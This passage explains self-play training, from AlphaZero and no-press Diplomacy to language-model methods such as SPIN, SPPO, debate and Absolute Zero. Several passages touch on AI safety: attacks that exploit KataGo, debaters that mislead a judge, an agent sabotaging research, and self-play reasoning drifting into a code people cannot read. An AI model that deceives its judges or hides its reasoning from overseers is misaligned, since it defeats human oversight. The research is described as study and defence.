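plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here p is the network's probability for a move, and the sum covers all moves. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44. The second term moves the network's probabilities toward those of the search, so B's rises from 5% toward 75%. The next search starts from these better proposals and is stronger for it. As Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, each round produces better games, which in turn train a better network.

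The search provides a training signal for every move, whereas the game's result provides at most one bit per game. The extra signal needs no outside data, because the rules of Go determine the best move in every position and the search computes part of what they imply.

Search also helps with a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rarely rewards answers the model almost never produces. Go has only 362 possible moves, so the search can try unlikely ones, and the researchers added random noise to the move probabilities to encourage this. A language model has far too many possible responses to explore in the same way.

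### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate human experts. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for longer, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed inputs, which weakens this result as evidence against human data.

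AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and eventually chose some new ones over them. It learned in a different order from people, learning ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, much later in its training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, could handle draws and did not rely on the symmetry of the Go board. They trained a separate network for each game with nearly identical settings. AlphaZero's opponents included Stockfish, a leading chess program, and Elmo, a leading shogi program. People had refined the methods of both programs over many years.

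| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
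| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In a later match of 1,000 chess games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, according to Scientific American. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

### Why a copy makes a good teacher

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the two are always about equally strong and each wins about half the games. A result is most informative when the odds are even. A beginner wouldn't learn much from playing a champion, and a learner would eventually outgrow a fixed program, but a copy improves as the learner does. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 70 hours, its games involved several battles at once and could end in a half-point win.

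Scoring the games also takes no human time. AlphaZero played about 1,360 chess games per second during training. At one minute per game, a person would need 84 years without a break to judge all 44 million. The results are always correct, so there is no reward model whose mistakes the program could exploit.

### When self-play leads to unbeatable play

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for each option.

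Self-play does not always find the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest version may cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. One solution is for the program to respond to the average of all its opponent's past play. Its own average play then approaches the equilibrium of one third for each option.

Other procedures work by reducing regret, which is how much more a player would have won per round by using the best single strategy throughout. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies and ū the first player's average payoff. If neither player's regret exceeds a small number ε, then

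(the most anyone could win against ȳ) − ū ≤ ε

ū − (the least x̄ could win against anyone) ≤ ε

Adding the two lines cancels ū:

(the most anyone could win against ȳ) − (the least x̄ could win against anyone) ≤ 2ε

In a balanced game, the first quantity is at least zero, so x̄ loses at most 2ε per round on average against any opponent. This bound shrinks toward zero as regret does.

The cancellation works only because the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. When players share some interests, there may be several incompatible equilibria. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who learned one will do badly among people who learned the other. Adding players causes a similar problem even if their total winnings are fixed, because two of them can gain by cooperating against a third. Self-play can still work without the guarantee, as it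 has in six-player poker, where players mostly compete.

### Diplomacy and the need for human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player, and the support counts only if it exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

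Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, to play Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%. In the full game, they placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. DORA scored 11%, below the 14.3% that seven equally good players would average. When they placed one SearchBot among six DORAs, SearchBot scored 1.1%.

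Each program did badly among players with different habits. The same happened between two DORAs that had trained separately, starting from different random states, and had learned to coordinate in different ways. The first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

More computation would not necessarily fix this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, because nothing in the rules favours English over any other code.

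Their solution was to train a network to imitate human players and then penalise self-play for moving away from it. The program maximised

expected score − λ · (KL divergence from the imitation network)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in training on human ratings. Here the penalty keeps the program close to human conventions. Starting from human data was not enough by itself. A program that began as an imitator but then trained freely drifted away from human play, and it scored 15% against a mix of other programs. The two versions with the penalty scored 28% and 29%.

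The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, placing one program and six people in each game. The two penalised programs ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that the best programs outplayed the best people, but the programs' lead over DORA is much clearer.

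### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so self-play should be safest there. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. When the attacker searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

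The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, but this worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers blocked that tactic, a new attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it lost the stones.

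The attacker played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but further training produced new attackers that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and separately built a Go program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The table shows how well ring attacks worked against each defence after the attacker had trained against it.

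| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search does help the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences also made attacks take more compute to train, but none prevented them.

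The attacks are consistent with the theory, whose proofs concern idealised procedures, some of which must visit every position repeatedly. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so KataGo's network trains on a tiny fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest. In ordinary self-play, its opponent has the same blind spots and so rarely exploits them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, but they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

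In other games too, strong average play can hide serious weaknesses. DORA beat top humans at two-player Diplomacy, but a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of its games against DORA.

### Conditions for self-play

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method applies most directly to zero-sum games in which both players can see everything. Together with the later results, their work suggests four conditions under which self-play can replace human examples:

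- The rules must be exact. AlphaGo Zero's search used them to find the legal moves and the position that each would produce.
- The simulator must be cheap. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to play its games and 64 newer ones to train its network. A task that needs a laboratory experiment or a person's reply cannot provide 44 million attempts in nine hours.
- The result must be certain. Even Go needed some care here, because the scoring methods people use can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero trained with a stricter method that can score any final position. A proof checker gives similar certainty in mathematics, which let DeepMind's AlphaProof adapt AlphaZero's approach without needing an opponent.
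- There must be two sides with opposed interests. Researchers can design word games for language models that meet this condition, but most conversation is cooperative and depends on conventions that a model has to learn from people.

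## Language models competing with copies and earlier versions

A language model can play against itself if there is a way to determine the winner. In a simple game, the rules can determine it, as they do in Go. Researchers have also rewarded models for distinguishing demonstrations from their own answers, for writing answers that people would prefer, and for persuading a judge. These methods differ a lot in how much human text and judgement they still need.

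### Games with fixed rules

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three small two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck and gives each player one card. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods such as wheat and wood that they value differently. Both can gain from a trade, but the training reward treats one player's win as the other's loss.

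One model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying which player it is. On each turn it reads the state of the game, writes out its reasoning and states a move. Each player receives a reward only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then makes everything the winner wrote, including the reasoning, more likely and everything the loser wrote less likely.

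As with repeated attempts at a mathematics problem, what counts is the reward relative to an average. Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average, b, for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, they update it as

b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R

and adjust the model in proportion to R − b. One average for both players would stay near zero and correct nothing, because their rewards always cancel out. Late in one run, the first player was winning 62% of games and losing 38%, an average reward of 0.24. A win for the first player then counts as 0.76 and a win for the second as 1.24, so the model gets less credit for merely going first. Without separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

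The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in the games. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model:

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
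| Imitating 52,000 games by the larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play on poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| The mathematics problems, then self-play | 48.1 |

Self-play added 10.5 points without using any mathematics problems, almost as much as the 12 points from training on problems with known answers. Three runs with different random seeds also averaged 44.5. But the two gains mostly overlap, since self-play added only 2.1 points after the mathematics training.

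Part of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions. At the start, the model played tic-tac-toe worse than a player choosing moves at random, and its games lasted 1.7 moves on average, probably because it kept breaking the rules. Models that had already had post-training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9 to 25.9, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek went from 60.4 to 61.8.

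The fixed-opponent control shows that learning to follow the rules does not fully explain the benchmark gains. The model trained against Gemini learned to play, going from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its average benchmark score did not rise. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit Gemini's habits. In self-play, the model kept winning only 51% or 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so the games stayed challenging.

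The results of the games cannot have taught the model much mathematics. Training used 51,200 samples, and a result with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results held at most about 10 kilobytes in total. More likely, the games reinforced habits of reasoning that the model already had. When GPT-4.1 classified the model's writing, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of late poker games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, because few mathematics problems require them.

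People still have to design the games, and the gains levelled off with longer training. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) then had a model write new environments for itself.

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play Adversarial Taboo against itself. In this game, an attacker knows a secret word and a defender does not. The attacker tries to get the defender to say the word without realising it, but may not say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, and loses if the guess is wrong. A simple text search can determine who won, and using 50,000 common words as secret words gives the games a wide range of topics.

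LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B could not reliably follow the game's rules, so they were first trained to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Three rounds of self-play followed, each reinforcing only the winners' turns. LLaMA's average over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. However, the self-play stage also included ordinary instruction-following examples, and a model trained on the GPT-4 games and those examples without self-play reached 51.2. Self-play itself therefore added about 1.4 points for LLaMA and about 1 point for the larger Baichuan model.

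Cheng and colleagues also tried two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess-My-City. After self-play on either one, LLaMA scored slightly below its original average. That fits the idea that competition helps, though Guess-My-City's much narrower range of topics could also explain its result.

### Demonstrations as the standard

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, replaced the rules of a game with a collection of demonstrations. Their method is called SPIN. In each round, the previous version of the model answers every prompt in the collection. The new version then learns to tell the demonstration, y, from the old version's answer, y′, by minimising

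loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) − β ln(π(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x)) )

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration always treated as the preferred answer, so nobody has to compare answers. The newly trained model becomes the opponent in the next round.

One prompt asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration included a caveat about lacking current data and gave buses as the usual choice. The original model's answer was that 55% of commuters drove, 23% used public transport, 12% cycled and 10% walked, figures that were probably made up. After one round of SPIN, its answer described the options without percentages. Ordinary fine-tuning would have made the demonstration more likely, but it would not have used the model's own mistaken answer in training.

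A small example shows why the process stops. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The demonstrations give A 80% of the time, and the old model gives each answer half the time. The demonstration is then A and the model's answer B in 40% of all pairs, and the reverse is true in 10%. The loss is lowest when the new model treats A as the winner with 80% probability. If β = 1, this multiplies the odds of A by four, so the new model gives A 80% of the time, as the demonstrations do.

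In the next round, both sources give A 80% of the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 16% of pairs. If the model raises the log-odds of A by 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on half of the mismatched pairs and rises to 1.31 on the other half, for an average of 0.81. Any change in the log-odds increases the average loss. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that once the model's answers have the same distribution as the data, its current parameters already minimise the loss.

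SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The model had already trained on 200,000 dialogues, and SPIN reused 50,000 of their prompts. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1 point together. More passes of ordinary fine-tuning on all 200,000 dialogues improved the average by less than 1%. By the second round, SPIN did better than DPO trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

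SPIN can therefore get considerably more out of a set of demonstrations than imitation alone. But it cannot reward an answer for being better than the demonstration, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed data limits its performance. If the demonstrations contain a common error, a perfectly trained model will make it just as often. The experiment doesn't directly test how much SPIN gets from human writing, because OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues.

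### Preferences as a game between two policies

A preference game has no such ceiling, because a new answer can win by being better than any existing one. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. The two probabilities add up to one, so one policy's gain is the other's loss. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training towards the equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

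The usual method gives every answer a single reward, which cannot represent some patterns of preference. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each group's preferences are consistent, but two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. A would need to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

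The game still has a solution when preferences follow this pattern. A policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The methods differ more sharply if the groups are slightly unequal. Suppose group 1 has 30% of the raters and the others have 35% each. C then gets the highest reward by a small margin, and a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty always answers C. The equilibrium policy answers A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Munos and colleagues think such a mixture matches people's diverse preferences better, and it also changes smoothly as the groups change in size. But the policy doesn't depend on which group a user belongs to, so many users will still get an answer they dislike.

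It is unclear how common cycles like this are in real ratings. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites research from 1954 for the claim that we can't assume human preferences are free of them. There is also some indirect evidence from language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the work on Nash learning found that a model comparing two answers directly can predict preferences more accurately than one scoring each answer separately.

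The method that Wu and colleagues propose, SPPO, updates the policy in rounds:

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · e^(η · P(y beats π_old)) / Z(x)

P is the probability that answer y beats a random answer from the old policy, η sets the size of the step, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of three equal groups, if the old policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, C wins 57% of its comparisons against this policy, A wins 50% and B wins 43%. With η = 1, the update raises C to 21.4%, lowers B to 18.7%, and barely changes A.

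As C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, then A. The policy can keep cycling this way. The proof covers only the average of all the versions, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds. Storing and running every earlier version of a language model would take a lot of memory and computation.

Munos and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, μ. The first player's payoff becomes

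P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which is also the target of the later algorithms that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses. In their method, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the starting model, and they prove that the latest version then approaches the equilibrium. The proof assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which a neural network cannot do.

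Munos and colleagues also tried the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A policy trained against a blend of itself and a small share of the starting model beat a policy trained by pure self-play 59% of the time. A policy trained only against the starting model beat the pure self-play policy 21% of the time. Pure self-play was about even with ordinary training on a reward model, winning 49% of the time. They say the comparison with ordinary training isn't a fair test of which method is better, because it also depends on the quality of the reward and preference models.

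Wu and colleagues reported clearer gains with SPPO. They used 60,000 prompts, and the model being trained wrote all the responses. After training, Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 Turbo 28.5% of the time on a benchmark that corrects for answer length, up more than 11 percentage points. Llama-3-8B reached 38.8%.

A small existing preference model called PairRM, rather than a person, compared these answers during training. Self-play supplied new answers, but all the information about which were better came from PairRM, so the policy can also learn PairRM's mistakes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, repeatedly applying DPO with the same judge tended to worsen results on other benchmarks, but SPPO avoided this. *S-SPPO* (2026) points out another weakness in SPPO, which doesn't adjust the judge's margin of preference for how similar in meaning the two answers are.

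### Debates before a weaker judge

Preference games still need a judge who can tell which answer is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two models could help a weaker judge by arguing. The models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The models train by self-play to win. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

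In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can decide. A judge with limited time can settle a question in the class NP if someone supplies a short proof to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins certain games. The full argument may have an enormous number of branches, but the debaters need to follow only one. Each challenges the step where the opponent is wrong, until what they still dispute is simple enough for the judge to check.

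However, perfect debaters may need impossible amounts of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original scheme lets the honest side simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed versions in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

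Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. This task is much easier than judging an argument in words, because nobody can dispute a pixel's value.

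In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate in ordinary language. The debaters, two copies of Llama-3-8B, could read a short story, but the judge saw only the parts of it they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then a reply. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates.

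The debaters first imitated transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then trained on their own speeches, using a version of DPO that rewarded each speech based on how confident the judge would then be in the speaker's side. The reward never used the correct answer, but the judge's accuracy still rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters got better at winning. Another researcher's earlier attempt to train debaters had not produced a significant improvement.

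As a control, Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant" to persuade the judge with no opponent. Half the time, it had to argue for the wrong answer. Better consultants did not make the judge more accurate. In another version, the judge read speeches from consultants on both sides, neither of whom had seen the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap in accuracy with debate, so hearing both sides accounts for much of the benefit. But accuracy rose with persuasive skill only in debate, which suggests that replying to an opponent matters as that skill increases.

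This is encouraging because training on a rater's approval can teach models to mislead, as Wen and colleagues found. But 4 points is a modest gain, and the setup favoured debate in at least one way, since one side always had the correct answer. When the question is open, both debaters may be wrong. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, whereas a highly capable model might also reason better than the judge.

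A larger problem is that a model that wins debates may not be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. Among other things, they would have to show that a model that debates well is mostly honest and that it stays honest once in use. Buhl and colleagues consider both to be open research problems. Biases in the judge are a further concern, and are the subject of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

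### Whether the language drifts

Copies of a model that train mainly with one another might develop a dialect, as people do when they speak mainly among themselves. A phrase needs to work only on another copy, so small quirks could grow each round until people no longer understood the text. Similarly, Diplomacy programs that trained only by playing themselves developed habits that didn't fit with other players'.

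The risk that players will develop a private code depends on what they gain from it. In a cooperative guessing game, a code would help both players. In Adversarial Taboo, the attacker loses if the defender works out the word, so the two have little reason to develop one. In debates and preference games, the text also has to win over an outside judge. In SPIRAL's games, the result depends on the moves and not on how the reasoning before them is worded, so the reward does nothing to keep that reasoning readable.

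SPIRAL is a useful test of language drift, especially because it used no KL penalty and no human text during self-play. Benchmark scores rose over 400 steps, so any drift did not damage the model's ability to read and answer questions. However, the benchmarks check only the answers and would miss reasoning that had become hard for people to follow. The model trained without separate averages stopped reasoning altogether, so its language had clearly degenerated. Using separate averages fixed this without any human data.

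Cheng and colleagues used both a KL penalty and instruction data to protect their models' general language ability. Their players still said less as self-play went on, and Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8. Self-play probably did not cause the drop, because the comparison model with the same imitation training and instruction data but no self-play fell to 57.5.

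The effect of a KL penalty depends on which model it measures divergence from. During self-play, Cheng and colleagues measured divergence from a copy of the model made at the start of each round, which limits how fast the language changes. Measuring from the original model would also limit how far the language can change overall. Suppose an odd phrase has a probability of 0.1% and triples in each of five rounds, reaching 24%. With a new copy each round, the penalty for using the phrase is always based on ln 3, or 1.1. Measured from the original model, the final penalty would be based on ln 243, or 5.5.

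Their instruction data does provide a fixed reference, but GPT-3 wrote it, so it reflects human usage only indirectly. A moderate KL penalty gave the best reasoning scores, and increasing the weight of the instruction data beyond a certain point helped little. Munos and colleagues measured divergence from the fixed starting model, and got their best results when they also mixed some of that model into the opponent. In both cases, staying close to earlier language seems to help performance, but neither experiment measured whether people could still understand the text.

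A fixed reference also has the drawback of heavily penalizing any answer that the starting model would rarely write, even if that answer works very well. AlphaGo Zero had no such penalty and could drop standard human move sequences when it found better ones.

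## Models that set problems for themselves

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so AlphaGo Zero could produce all its training positions by playing. Mathematics and programming have no such starting position, so a model that learns by solving problems needs a supply of them, and people wrote most of the problems that developers use. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to reduce the dependence on human-written problems by training models to both write and solve problems.

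### The loop

In each round, a proposer (some papers call it a challenger or a conjecturer) writes a problem and a solver attempts it several times. The proposer and solver are usually one model with two sets of instructions, or two copies of the same model. A verifier, meaning anything that decides whether an answer is right, then marks the attempts. Training makes the solver's successful attempts more likely and pushes the proposer towards problems of a useful difficulty.

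Many of these systems use an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the average for that problem, as simpler reinforcement learning does, but also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group of attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the solver makes ten attempts, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

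| Right answers out of 10 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.33 | −3.00 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

For n attempts at a solve rate of p, the total is 2n√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is a half.

The proposer therefore shouldn't simply try to defeat the solver, as a Go player would, because it could do that by writing impossible problems, and then neither role would improve. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the two roles in theorem proving as asymmetric but cooperative. Most existing theory of self-play concerns opponents, and its guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't carry over to cooperative roles.

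### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short Python programs and turn them into problems. Each problem hides one of three parts: the program, an input, or the output that the program gives for that input.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers and adds up the two largest that remain. It also supplies an input, [3, 8, 8, 5]. Python runs the program and returns 13. The system can now set three types of task:

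- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 13. A solver that forgets about the duplicates will answer 16.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The answer [6, 7] is as good as the original, because the verifier runs the program on whatever input the solver gives.
- Induction: the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The verifier also tests the result on pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that just lists the known answers will fail.

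The proposer doesn't have to supply the right answer, because Python computes it. Before using a proposed program, the system runs it to check that it finishes without errors and returns a value. It rejects programs using certain packages that could harm the computer, and it runs each program twice to check that the output stays the same.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the correct format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward for a valid task depends on the solve rate:

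reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − solve rate

If the solver predicts 13 in two of eight attempts, the solve rate is 25% and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If the solver succeeds in six, the reward is only 0.25.

One model plays both roles, but inventing a program is very different from predicting an output. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept a separate reward average and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type, and compared each reward with others from the same combination. This is a variation on the GRPO formula, which compares attempts at a single problem.

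The researchers started the process with one program, which returns its input unchanged, although they say the model could have started without it. The system then stored every valid task. Each time the proposer had to write a new task, the system showed it a few earlier ones and told it to write something different.

The researchers tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

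| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

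Larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though the models trained only on programs. The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable system trained on human-written problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems.

However, the two systems started from different models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model. From that model, Absolute Zero scored about 46.8, slightly above the 46.3 of a system trained on 8,500 human-written problems but below Open-Reasoner-Zero. From the coder model, it scored well above the 44.3 of a system trained on 22,000 human-curated coding examples. From Llama, it scored below the 20.5 achieved by training on human-written problems. In these tests, problems the model set itself could often replace several thousand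 human ones, but they did not clearly beat a large collection of human problems.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the plain model after ordinary post-training, averages 37.0 in mathematics, close to the score of about 38.4 that the plain model reached with Absolute Zero. Much of the mathematics gain from Absolute Zero may therefore come from getting the model to use skills it already had. Whether this kind of training can create new ability is a separate dispute.

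Zhao and colleagues also argue that their method transfers unusually well. Six systems trained on human coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, while Absolute Zero's two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2. Four of the six started from the Instruct model, which had less room to improve. But the two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Absolute Zero's advantage still looks large.

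### A majority vote as the answer key

Python can't check answers to questions written in ordinary words. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead used a vote among the solver's own answers. They trained two copies of a pretrained model in turn.

First, the proposer writes mathematics questions, and a frozen copy of the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

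reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

Suppose the solver answers 42 five times, 40 three times and 36 twice. Then 42 wins the vote, p is 0.5, and the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. If nine of the ten answers had been 42, the reward would have been 0.2. The system also subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The penalty is 0.2 for a question in a group of similar ones that makes up a fifth of the batch.

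The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those where between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and trains the solver to give the most common answer. The filter removes very easy questions and also many that are ambiguous or make no sense, since the solver's answers to those tend to differ. In one experiment, removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 30.4 to 24.3.

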